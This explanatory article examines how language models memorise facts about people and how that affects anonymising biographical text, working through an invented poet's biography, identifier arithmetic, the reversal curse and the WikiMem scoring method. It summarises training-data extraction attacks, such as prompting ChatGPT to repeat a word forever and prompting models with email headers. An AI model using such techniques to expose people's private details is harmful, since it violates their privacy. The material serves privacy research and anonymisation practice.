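# Personal facts memorised by large language models and the anonymisation of biographical text

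## What it means for a model to remember a person and for a text to be anonymous

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn facts about people from their training text, much of which comes from the public web, including Wikipedia. A model can then answer questions about a named person. Sometimes it can also supply the name when a user gives it a description with the name removed. Anonymisation means changing a text so that nobody can reasonably identify its subject. The practice is much older than language models, but anyone who releases a text about a person now has to consider that readers can ask a chatbot to identify that person.

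Suppose an archive wants to publish this invented biography:

> (Name removed), born in 1958, grew up in Port Ellerby, an island town of 9,000 people, where her father captained the ferry. She trained as a vet and ran the town's practice for twenty years. In 2004 she won her country's national poetry prize for a book about lighthouses. She later served one term on the town council.

A neighbour would recognise her from the first two sentences. A stranger with a search engine would look up who won the prize in 2004. Someone else might paste the paragraph into a chatbot and ask who it describes, without looking anything up. Whether the chatbot can name her probably depends on how much people have written about her online. It may well produce her name if she has a long Wikipedia article in several languages, but it may not if the only traces are a prize list and some local news items. The neighbour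 and the stranger could identify her just as easily in either case.

### Models, training text and Wikipedia

A language model is a program that takes a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It produces text by picking one token after another. During training, developers run the model over a very large collection of documents and adjust its parameters (billions of internal numbers) to improve its predictions. The trained model does not look anything up in those documents, so anything it can reproduce about the poet of Port Ellerby without outside help comes from its parameters.

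Wikipedia is a small part of the training text by volume. For OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published their data, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists 3.7 billion tokens from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks out of about 3.9 trillion, or roughly 0.1 per cent. The developers also included these tokens in the much smaller pool of selected text from which they drew the last stage of pretraining. The share probably understates Wikipedia's importance as a source of facts about people, because its biographies state birth, education and career in a regular form and many other websites repeat them. Wikidata, a companion database that volunteers have edited since 2012, holds the same kind of information as structured entries (a person, a property such as place of birth, and a value) and supplies some of the data in the summary boxes beside Wikipedia articles.

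### Verbatim memorisation and memorised facts

A training text might contain the sentence "Ines Harcastle, born in Port Ellerby in 1958, was the ferry captain's second daughter." A model has memorised the sentence verbatim if it reproduces the rest exactly when given the first few words. It has memorised a fact from the sentence if it can answer "Port Ellerby" when asked where Ines Harcastle comes from, however the question is worded. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *FictionalQA*. They test verbatim memorisation by splitting a training passage in two and checking whether the model completes the first half exactly. They test factual memorisation by asking about facts that appeared in the model's training only inside documents. They note that models very often learn a fact without memorising any document that contains it.

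*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) represents each fact as a triplet of subject, relationship and object, here (Ines Harcastle, place of birth, Port Ellerby). A memorised fact is a link between a person, a property and a value that the model can reproduce from its parameters. Rewording a biography removes any match with the training text but leaves every such link intact.

Measurements of verbatim memorisation can therefore be falsely reassuring. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the largest OLMo 2 model, with 32 billion parameters, the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 0.74% of the passages. To see how often it would succeed because the wording was predictable, they ran the same test on 5,000 passages from entries dated after the training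 cutoff, which it cannot have memorised. The rate for these later passages was close to zero at 50 tokens. At 10 tokens it was 1.84%, compared with 7.54% for the training passages, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation at that length could be due to predictable wording.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that the same model scores 88.0 out of 100 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. This score isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure, which counts randomly drawn passages, because TriviaQA grades short answers to questions somebody thought worth asking. Still, the model plainly knows much of what is in Wikipedia, even though it can recite almost none of it. Trivia questions favour well-known subjects, so the score is weak evidence of what the model knows about someone obscure, such as a provincial vet.

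A correct answer does not prove that a fact is stored in the model's parameters, either. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of what models memorise, point out that a model may guess a person's nationality from the name, or deduce where a student studies from where the student's professor teaches. They also describe a definition that is close to the problem of a biography with the name removed. Under this definition, a model links one piece of personal information to others if including the others in the prompt raises its probability for the first. An address with no name attached may harm nobody, but harm starts when details such as a town, a profession and a prize together raise the probability of one particular name.

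### Identifiers, masking and anonymisation

A direct identifier, such as a full name or a passport number, singles out a person by itself. An indirect identifier, such as an occupation or a year of birth, fits many people but narrows down who the person could be when combined with others. Usage varies, however. In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, gives a unique number that an organisation assigns to someone as its example of an indirect identifier, though that number would be a direct identifier under the definition above.

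Three operations on the biography are easy to confuse:

- Masking replaces names and other marked spans with a placeholder, as "(name removed)" does above.
- Pseudonymisation replaces the name with a stand-in, say "Subject 14", while somebody keeps the information that leads back to the person.
- Anonymisation changes the text so that its subject can no longer reasonably be identified by anyone. It describes a result, and masking may or may not achieve it.

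In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used "de-identified" for data without names, addresses and phone numbers, and wrote that people often mistakenly think such data is anonymous. The ICO likewise does not count masking alone as an anonymisation technique.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) now provides direct evidence for running text. Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, and removed all personal names. They then took 143 interviews whose subject at least one model had identified, and removed the remaining named entities with a standard masking tool, which changed 0.42% of the characters. At least one of twelve model set-ups still named the right person in 85.3% of these interviews. Nearly all the set-ups had web search. Wen and Li found that ordinary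 phrasing made people identifiable, such as a description of a role next to a project and a span of years. The 85.3% does not apply to interviews in general, because the sample included only people whom a model had already identified, all of whom had pages about themselves online.

### How indirect identifiers combine

Information theory measures in bits how much a set of facts narrows down who someone could be. Each bit halves the number of candidates. There are about 8 billion people in the world, and 2 to the power of 33 is about 8.6 billion, so about 33 bits are enough to pick out one person. A fact that is true of a share *p* of people supplies −log₂ *p* bits, so rarer facts supply more. In a primer, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, calculates that a birthday without the year supplies 8.51 bits, living in the Beverly Hills postcode 90210, with 21,733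 inhabitants, supplies 18.21, and living in a Louisville postcode with 452 inhabitants supplies 23.81.

For the poet, suppose one in 80 people in the town was born in 1958 and one in 2,000 is a vet. If we count the 9,000 townspeople as the people who come from Port Ellerby, the calculation is as follows.

| Fact | Share of those remaining | Bits | Expected number who fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Port Ellerby | 9,000 in 8 billion | 19.8 | 9,000 |
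| Woman | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 4,500 |
| Born in 1958 | 1 in 80 | 6.3 | 56 |
| Vet | 1 in 2,000 | 11.0 | 0.03 |

Even without the ferry, the council and the poems, four facts that each look harmless provide about 38 bits, five more than are needed to identify one person. The expected number of other people who fit the description is 0.03, so the chance that a second person fits it is about 3 in 100.

Bits can simply be added up only when the facts are independent. Someone who knows a person's birthday learns nothing from the star sign. By the EFF's calculation, "Capricorn" gives 1.63 bits to someone who knows only that the birthday is in December, and 3.58 bits to someone who knows nothing about the person. In the biography, "ran the town's practice" adds little once the reader knows the town and the profession. But if the prize had only one winner in 2004, the clause about it gives all 33 bits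 to anyone with a list of winners, so it works as a direct identifier even though it contains no name.

Facts that fit only one person identify nobody until someone has a source that connects them to a name. Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter roll of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which listed the name, address, postcode, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. Two sexes, five postcodes and a century of birth dates make 365,000 possible combinations, so most voters probably shared theirs with no one else. Hospital records released without names also included postcode, birth date and sex, so anyone with both datasets could match them. From 1990 census figures, Sweeney estimated that five-digit postcode, sex and full date of birth were likely to single out 87% of Americans, 216 million of 248 million.

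People still widely quote Sweeney's 87%, but it is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle lacked the details of Sweeney's method needed to fully explain the difference, but suspected that it came from the coarse age data in the 1990 census at postcode level. Golle sets out the whole calculation, so "about six in ten" is the safer figure. Cook, in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, calculates that the three facts together carry 29.7 bits of information, while singling out one person in the US population takes 28 to 29. That margin is small and only an average, which helps explain why many people in crowded postcodes share their combination with someone else.

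Golle also found, more usefully for an editor, that replacing the full date of birth with the year cuts the share of Americans whom the three facts single out from 63% to 0.2%. The typical person under 50 then shares the combination with about 200 others. Less precise facts do protect people when there are only three of them, but a biography has dozens.

How much to conclude from the 33 bits is disputed. In *33 bits nonsense* (2011), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, attacked privacy advocates who had declared de-identification a myth, but it accepted that the basic idea behind the figure is simple and not in question. *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, a retrospective on ten years of de-anonymisation attacks, treats the low number as the reason why records with many data points per person have proved so easy to trace. The arithmetic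 shows what a perfectly informed reader could do, but not how many readers are that well informed. Language models matter here because they give everyone access to much of the reference information such a reader would need.

### From the text to a name

There are three ways a model can identify the person in a biography that omits their name, and researchers have begun to separate them by experiment. The model can use memory, matching the facts in the text to a person about whom it has memorised facts. It can use attribute inference, working out traits the text does not state, such as a nationality from a turn of phrase. This adds indirect identifiers and does not require the model to have stored anything about that person. It can also use web search to find pages that match the details and give the name.

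Three of the models that Wen and Li tested named between 15% and 28% of the 822 interviewees from memory alone, with search switched off. All three have openly published parameters, so anyone with good enough hardware can run them without the companies that made them seeing how they are used.

Britain uses the motivated intruder test to judge whether a text is anonymous. The test is whether someone who wants to identify the subject, and makes a reasonable effort, would be likely to succeed. The ICO describes this intruder as reasonably competent, with access to the internet, libraries and public documents, and willing to question people who may know more. The intruder could be a journalist, a stalker, an estranged partner or a researcher trying to prove a point. The guidance lists generative AI chatbots among the obvious sources, along with church records, genealogy websites and press archives.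 Pasting the text into a chatbot is therefore part of the ordinary test in Britain, though how the law treats the result is a separate question. The guidance has been under review since a new data act became law in June 2025.

A lucky guess at who a biography describes does not count as a disclosure, because the intruder needs some certainty that the text is about one person and not another. This matters for chatbots, which will often give a name whether or not there is evidence for it. The ICO advises starting with recorded information and established fact before considering what private individuals know, because it is easier to find out what is on record. Recorded information creates most of the risk for a public figure, but the people who could recognise someone with almost no web presence are mainly family, colleagues and neighbours, and testing a language model will not reveal what they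 know.

A biography is harder to protect than a table of records. The publisher of a table can often drop the dates of birth and keep the diagnoses, which are what researchers need, but in a biography the identifying details are the content. The usual remedy is generalisation, which replaces a precise value with a broader one. Applied thoroughly to the poet's biography, it would leave a professional woman from a small community who also wrote, which few people would want to read about. Adding false details would mislead honest readers as well as intruders. Masking the name would leave a list of properties and values with only the subject blank, and a model's knowledge of a person can be written down in the same form.

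## How facts about a person come to be stored in a model

A model stores facts about people because they improve its predictions. Take the sentence "Ines Harcastle was born in Port Ellerby." When the model reaches "Port" during training, the training program computes a penalty from the probability *p* that the model gave to "Ellerby". The penalty in bits is −log₂ *p*, the same formula that measures how far a fact narrows down who someone could be. If *p* was one in a thousand, the penalty is about 10 bits. The program then works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have reduced the penalty, and shifts each one a little in that direction. One such step usually changes very little. After many steps, the probability of "Ellerby" may reach one half, which lowers the penalty to 1 bit. The fact is stored as many small adjustments that together make "Port Ellerby" likely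 after Harcastle's name, rather than as a separate record about her.

A model can have a low penalty whether it has memorised the fact or only the sentence. It may have linked the town to the name, or only to the exact words that came before the town in one document.

### Why varied wording matters

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1, separated these two cases by experiment. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and generated a six-sentence biography for each, using about 50 templates per sentence. They trained small models from scratch on these biographies alone, then fine-tuned them (trained them further on a smaller dataset) on questions and answers about half of the people. Finally, they tested the models on the same questions about the other half, whose biographies were in the training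 data but without any questions about them.

With one biography per person, the models reproduced the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. They did best on birth dates, at 33%, because the birth date always came straight after the name. More training didn't help, and a model with 682 million parameters still failed after training on each biography 1,350 times. With five differently worded biographies per person and the sentences shuffled, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Five wordings in a fixed sentence order gave 41%, and one wording in five different sentence orders gave 70%.

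To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read the facts from the numbers the model computes internally at each token. In models trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name. These models had attached the employer to the preceding facts, such as the birth date and university. In models trained on varied biographies, the classifier could read all six facts almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the text, when the model had seen little more than the person's name. This is probably because the name is the one thing all the versions share, so attaching the facts to it lowers the penalty on every version.

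*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) gives two reasons for training models on invented biographies instead of web text. First, no fact in the set follows from another, so a correct answer must come from recall. Second, earlier studies found that small models trained on such data store and use facts much as large models do.

The results suggest that a person with a long Wikipedia article, several translations of it and many newspaper profiles resembles the people with five biographies. In the experiment, adding French translations alone raised accuracy to about 40%. Someone with a single staff page is closer to the people with one biography, but two further results suggest that this gives less protection than it seems to. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into the original training, the models correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the rest, even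 with one biography each. Web text also contains many questions and answers. When they gave varied biographies to only some of the people, whom they called celebrities, answers about everyone else improved as well.

### Repetition, timing and size

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested the same questions in more realistic conditions. They trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text, into which they had inserted chosen documents up to 256 times each. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus. Some of the documents were biographies of invented people, with a nationality, birthplace, birth date, university, occupation, email address and random ID number. Others were the opening sentences of real judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which describe the applicant. The researchers randomised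 how often each document appeared, so differences in recall come from the repetition and not from anything about the person.

After 16 insertions into the smaller corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model supplied a missing fact with close to 100% accuracy when the prompt contained the rest of the biography. It did much worse when the prompt contained only the person's name. The same number of insertions had less effect in the larger corpus, so memorisation depends on how often a fact appears relative to the rest of the corpus. The larger model needed fewer repetitions than the smaller one.

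Memorisation also depended on when the documents appeared in training. Among the models with 1 billion parameters, those shown the documents only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end, while those shown them only in the last quarter retained more than models shown them throughout. Models therefore probably memorise Wikipedia biographies better when developers return to Wikipedia late in training, as OLMo 2's developers did.

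Wei and colleagues also replaced the exact copies with paraphrases. In the larger model, this lowered accuracy from 100% to 89% when the prompt contained everything but the missing fact. When the prompt contained only the name, however, the model trained on many paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies, which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's result on a far larger scale. The models could reproduce email addresses under every kind of prompt, but never produced an ID number from the same biography when given only the name. So a model's lack of one fact about a person is weak evidence that it lacks the others.

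These numbers are hard to apply to commercial models. If only relative frequency mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,400 copies in a corpus of 15 trillion, the size that Wei and colleagues give for Llama 3. Few private people have 2,400 pages about them. But commercial models often have many more than 8 billion parameters, which lowers the number of copies needed by an amount nobody has measured.

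### How much a model can hold

Whether a model can store facts about obscure people depends partly on its capacity. In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.3, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models of many sizes on facts about up to 20 million invented people and calculated the minimum number of bits each model must have stored to reach its accuracy. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, almost regardless of their design. With 100 exposures to each fact, the best designs stored about 1 bit per parameter.

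We can use their figures to estimate how many people's details a model with 8 billion parameters could store. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possible days takes log₂ 67,200 = 16.0 bits. A birth city drawn from 200 takes 7.6 bits, a university from 300 takes 8.2, a major from 100 takes 6.6, an employer from 263 takes 8.0, and a choice of pronoun takes 1. The place of work follows from the employer, so it adds no bits. The total is about 48 bits per person, or 78 if we allow another 30 for the name.

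| Training | Bits per parameter | Bits in the whole model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 16 billion | 205 million |
| Each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 8 billion | 103 million |
| Each fact seen 100 times, with seven tokens of junk text for every useful one | 0.05 | 0.4 billion | 5 million |

These are upper limits, because a real model also has to store languages, programming and everything else. The last row shows that junk text cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but by only a factor of 3 at 300. Allen-Zhu and Li recovered most of the loss by putting a marker in front of every useful passage, much as a web address might precede a Wikipedia paragraph. This reduced the factor of 20 to 2, because the models learned, without being told, which source was worth storing. This may be another reason why a model is more likely to memorise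 a fact from Wikipedia than the same fact from an unknown site.

The four facts that single out the poet of Port Ellerby carry about 38 bits, which 19 parameters can store at 2 bits per parameter. If anything protects her, it is that her facts appear only a few times in the training text, not that the model lacks room for them.

Even that protection has weakened for people with a Wikipedia page. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original article text up to that point. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, stored 95–98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. The gap was much wider when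 it had to answer questions, which it could do for 84.6% of the facts it had stored from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed.

The study's measure of storage is lenient, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models trained on one biography per person would also have passed it. The study also draws its most obscure subjects from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia, so it does not cover people who appear only in a prize list and some local news items.

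### From the facts to a name

All of these results concern recalling a fact when given a name. A reader trying to identify the subject of an anonymised biography must instead work from the facts to the name. Ordinary training on "Ines Harcastle was born in Port Ellerby" makes the model more likely to produce the town after the name, but does not train it to predict the name after the town.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.2, tested whether their models could name a person from facts about them. Some prompts gave a date and city of birth, while the easiest gave all six facts and asked only for a first name. Accuracy was close to zero however many facts the prompt gave, and it stayed there with varied biographies, larger models and as many as 5 million people. It improved only when the training biographies put some of the facts before the name.

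Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) independently found the same effect and named it in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", each in 30 paraphrases. The table shows how often the model then answered correctly.

| Order in the training text | Asked for the description | Asked for the name |
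|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 0.1% | 96.7% |

After training on text that put the name before the description, the model was prompted with the description and gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. By this test, there was no trace of the fact in the reverse direction.

Berglund and colleagues then tested for the effect using facts about real people. They took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 who their parents were. GPT-4 identified the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked to name the celebrity child of each of these parents, it succeeded for 33%, even though only one of ten attempts had to be right. It named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. This evidence is weaker than the experiment with invented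 celebrities, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, which could explain the gap, but Berglund and colleagues found the same gap in Llama models without such training.

Of the two questions in the experiment, GPT-4 could answer only the one that asked for the name of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the private person in the pair. If an anonymised text describes a woman and mentions her famous son, a model can therefore identify her through him, a risk that an editor could easily miss.

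A model may still name the subject of a biography for several other reasons. The simplest is that the web often puts the description before the name. A sentence such as "The 2004 national poetry prize went to Ines Harcastle" trains a model to produce the name after the prize, which is the direction with 96.7% accuracy in the table. Well-known people also appear many times in both orders. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses Zipf's law to explain why the reversal curse persisted even with trillions of training tokens. A few things account for most mentions and the rest come up rarely, so an obscure person's facts may appear in only one order.

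Newer models also lose much less in the reverse direction. Calderon and colleagues asked about each Wikipedia fact in both directions, counting the order in the article as direct. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% in the direct order and 74% in reverse. This gap of about 9 percentage points shrank to 2 when the model generated intermediate text before answering. The questions differ from those about celebrities' parents, so the two sets of figures don't measure progress exactly, but a 9-point gap is still far from near-total failure.

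*Thinking to Recall* (2026) gives two reasons why intermediate text helps models answer questions that need no reasoning. Part of the benefit comes from the extra computation, whatever the text says. The rest comes from the content, because writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to reach. A model given the poet's biography could list poets from small islands and winners of national prizes, then check each name against the ferry and the veterinary practice. Each check goes from a name to its facts, which is the easier direction. Allen-Zhu and Li had already seen GPT-4 do something similar with the Bible. When asked for the verse before a given one, it wrote out the verse number, subtracted one and recited the verse with that number. With *Pride and Prejudice*, which has no verse numbers, it could give the next sentence 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8% of the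 time.

In Calderon and colleagues' tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the model could choose from a shortlist of answers. Wei and colleagues ran a test closer to identifying someone from a rewritten text. They inserted chat logs under invented usernames into the training data, then gave the model a description of one chatter. The description itself had never appeared in training. The model scored the description after each of ten usernames, and the username with the highest score counted as its choice. The larger model picked the right username up to 34% of the time for chats inserted 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing.

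Researchers disagree about how far the reversal problem has gone away. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) cautions that reasoning helps a model use evidence already in its context, but does not guarantee that it can retrieve a fact from its parameters in the reverse direction. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined training methods that fix the problem and found signs that models store the two directions as separate entries. If so, a model will struggle to name a person from facts about them until training has added the second entry. Developers can add it deliberately. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed only the fine-tuning data and raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reverse questions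 from near zero to 50%.

So an editor shouldn't rely on the reversal curse. It probably still gives some protection to people whom the web mentions rarely, and always with their name before the facts about them. But some of the models that Wen and Li tested could name ordinary people from memory alone.

### Reciting private details

The older evidence that models expose private people comes from studies of verbatim memorisation. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found hundreds of passages copied from its training data. The passages included names, phone numbers and email addresses, some of which appeared in only one training document. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from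 ChatGPT by asking it to repeat one word forever.

Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) distinguished memorisation from association. A memorisation attack prompts the model with the words that preceded an email address in the training text, while an association attack gives it little more than the owner's name. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025), which uses both attacks, cites their finding that memorisation attacks extract more. However, an intruder who has the preceding words usually has the document already, and one who has only the name must rely on the less effective attack.

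Recent measurements follow the same pattern. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training data of the Pythia models and prompted the models with the text before each one. The model with 6.9 billion parameters completed 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, completed 2.7%. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports prompting GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, 5,000 times with only an empty email header. The replies contained on average 374 different addresses that appear in its training data, in the published emails of the energy company Enron. Checking against the training data is essential because a model asked for an email address will nearly always produce something that looks like one. Some of the matches could still be chance combinations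 of common names with the company's address format.

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) argues that this kind of guessing explains most of the leakage that earlier studies reported. If the prompt contains "Ines Harcastle", a model can construct a plausible email address from the name without having stored anything. The study repeated several kinds of attack in 32 languages, controlling for such overlaps between the prompt and the answer, and found that they accounted for most of the apparent success. This is a serious objection to the high figures, but it does not show that models store no private details. In the Hubble experiment, the larger model picked the right email address from 15 very similar ones 86% of the time when the biography had appeared often enough in its training data.

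Commercial models can still reproduce long texts from their training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports almost complete copies of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. This shows that training a model to behave as a chatbot doesn't erase what it has memorised. But the study is limited evidence about private people, because it covered only 14 books, and famous novels appear in training data far more often than anyone's phone number. Filters that block exact copies don't solve the problem either, as *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) showed that models can reproduce memorised passages with small changes that such filters don't detect.

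### Is memorisation the main danger?

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers worry too much about models reciting pretraining data verbatim. They call this threat "overrated", especially for text that appeared fewer than four times. Developers now train models on huge, varied collections and pass over them only a few times, so a model has little chance to memorise a rare passage. Mireshghallah and Li see more harm in companies that keep users' conversations, agents that leak documents, models that infer traits from innocent text, and search tools that gather scattered details. In one of their examples, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's pet cat, a common answer to password recovery questions, in a comment hidden in a web page. Of the 1,322 AI privacy papers they reviewed, 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data, while less than 8% dealt with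 agents, inference and aggregation combined.

Most of this is convincing for people with little written about them. A model is unlikely to reproduce a single mention of the poet in a local newspaper word for word.

But the argument concerns verbatim recital, and a model can name the subject of a biography without reciting any text. Mireshghallah and Li explain that a model memorises fewer exact strings late in its training because it encodes generalised representations more efficiently. A memorised fact is a representation of that kind. Mireshghallah and Li also count leakage of meaning and leakage from one language into another among the real risks. The argument therefore does not reduce the danger that memorised facts pose for a public figure.

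Mireshghallah and Li also exempt fine-tuning from their criticism. A fine-tuning dataset is small, the developer trains on it many times, and it comes last in training. The Hubble models memorised most under these conditions. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its case notes could repeat facts about a patient with no web presence as often as otherwise happens only for famous people.

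## Measuring what a model knows about a named person

An archive that plans to release the poet's biography knows her name, so it can first give the name to a model and see which facts the model links to her. If the model supplies her birthplace, profession and prize from the name alone, the archive has good reason to edit or omit those facts.

A model that supplies nothing about her when given her name may still produce her name when given the prize, because of the reversal curse. An empty result therefore doesn't show that the biography is anonymous, and the archive also has to test directly whether a model can name her from it.

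Simply asking a chatbot how well it knows her is a poor check. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, had models choose which of two names they recognised better. Each model's ranking followed how widely known the names were among all the models tested (a correlation of about 0.6). It had almost no correlation with what that model had shown it knew. A more reliable check has five steps:

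1. Choose the properties that matter in the text, such as place of birth, profession and prize. Properties with only two or three common values, such as gender, reveal little because a guess is often right.
2. Write each fact as several differently worded sentences, since a model may succeed with one wording and fail with another.
3. Collect false values of the same kind. For Port Ellerby, these should include other small towns in the same country as well as famous cities.
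4. Run the same sentences with other names, to find out what the model would guess for anyone.
5. Count the fact as memorised only if the true value beats the false ones after correcting for that guess.

### Scoring a single fact

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduces WikiMem, a detailed version of this procedure originally developed to find out what a model would have to forget if someone demanded deletion. Staufer searched all of Wikidata, which took about 130 hours, and kept 243 properties that each have entries for at least 100 people. They range from occupation and spouse to blood type and criminal convictions. WikiMem contains 5,650 sentence templates for these properties and, for each property, 100 randomly drawn values that serve as false answers. The experiments use one plain statement and ten paraphrases per property.

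For each sentence, the method calculates the negative log-likelihood (NLL). This is the penalty that training reduces, added up over every token in the sentence, so a low NLL means that the model finds the sentence likely. The score for a person *h* and a value *v* is

*s*(*h*, *v*) = [NLL(*h*₀, *v*) − NLL(*h*, *v*)] − α × the average over *h*′ of [NLL(*h*₀, *v*) − NLL(*h*′, *v*)]

Here *h*₀ is a generic subject such as "This person", and each *h*′ is a garbled version of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". The first bracket measures how much more likely the value becomes when the person's name replaces the generic subject. The second measures how much of that gain a similar-looking name would also produce, perhaps because it sounds English. The weight α controls how much of the second bracket to subtract.

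Staufer set α to 1, which makes the two generic terms cancel:

*s*(*h*, *v*) = average NLL(*h*′, *v*) − NLL(*h*, *v*)

In the published results, then, the only correction comes from the garbled names. This still accounts for common values, because London is a likely birthplace for "Seni Harcastle" too, and for length, because a long place name adds tokens to both terms.

The table works through one phrasing for the poet, with invented penalties in bits and four false values instead of 100.

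| Birthplace | "This person" | Garbled names, average | Ines Harcastle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port Ellerby (true) | 24 | 21 | 12 | 9 |
| Leeds | 11 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| London | 6 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Chicago | 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Paris | 8 | 10 | 11 | −1 |

For Port Ellerby, the full formula gives (24 − 12) − (24 − 21) = 9, and the short one gives 21 − 12 = 9. The true value ranks first, so this phrasing counts as a success. If a person has several true values, such as two occupations, only one of them needs to rank first.

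London's penalty after her name is still 6 bits lower than Port Ellerby's, which makes London 64 times as likely. If asked where Ines Harcastle was born, this model would probably answer "London". The score can therefore detect a link too weak to appear in an ordinary answer. That is useful for screening, but a top rank doesn't prove that a stranger could learn the town by asking the model.

Staufer also measures how strong a link is. Each value's margin is its score minus the best score among the others, which gives 6 for Port Ellerby and −6, −8, −9 and −10 for the rest. The strength is the winner's margin minus the average margin, divided by the standard deviation of the margins: (6 + 5.4) / 5.85, or about 1.9. The strength can't exceed 2 with five candidates but can reach 10 with 101, so strengths are comparable only between tests with the same number of candidates.

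### Well-known and lesser-known people

Staufer ran the test on 200 people from Wikidata, 100 with high web presence and 100 with low, measuring web presence by Wikipedia page views, article length and number of language editions. The properties were occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. The 15 models had between 410 million and 70 billion parameters. Every model did substantially better on the well-known people. Llama 3.1-8B scored 38.8% for them and 22.4% for the lesser-known. Picking at random from one true and 100 false values would succeed about 1% of the time.

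Staufer describes the strict criterion behind these percentages in two ways. One passage defines the rate as the share of phrasings in which the true value ranks first, while another counts a fact as memorised only if the true value ranks first in all 11 phrasings. Only the first definition fits the published numbers. With the smallest model, Pythia-410M, 69 of the 100 lesser-known people scored above zero. Under the second definition, each of the 69 would need at least one of the five properties to count as memorised and so would score at least 20%, which would make the group average at least 13.8%. The published average is 4.4%. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) later described the criterion as a majority of phrasings, but similar arithmetic rules that out too.

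The 22.4% figure means that the model ranks the true value first in about 12 of the 55 sentences about a typical lesser-known person, compared with about 21 for a well-known person. It is not the share of facts the model has memorised, because the 12 successes could come mostly from one property that succeeds in every phrasing or be scattered across all five properties.

Llama 3.1-8B's rate for the well-known group rises above 80% under a lenient criterion, which counts a fact if any phrasing succeeds. Luck could explain some of this increase, since 11 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success about 10% of the time, but it can't explain most of it. Staufer gives no lenient figure for the lesser-known group. The lenient criterion is more relevant to someone releasing a text, because an intruder can reword a question as often as they like.

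The results for lesser-known people varied a great deal between models.

| Model | Average share of phrasings that succeeded | People with no success at all |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 31 of 100 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 11.7% | 7 of 100 |
| Pythia-12B | 9.5% | 17 of 100 |
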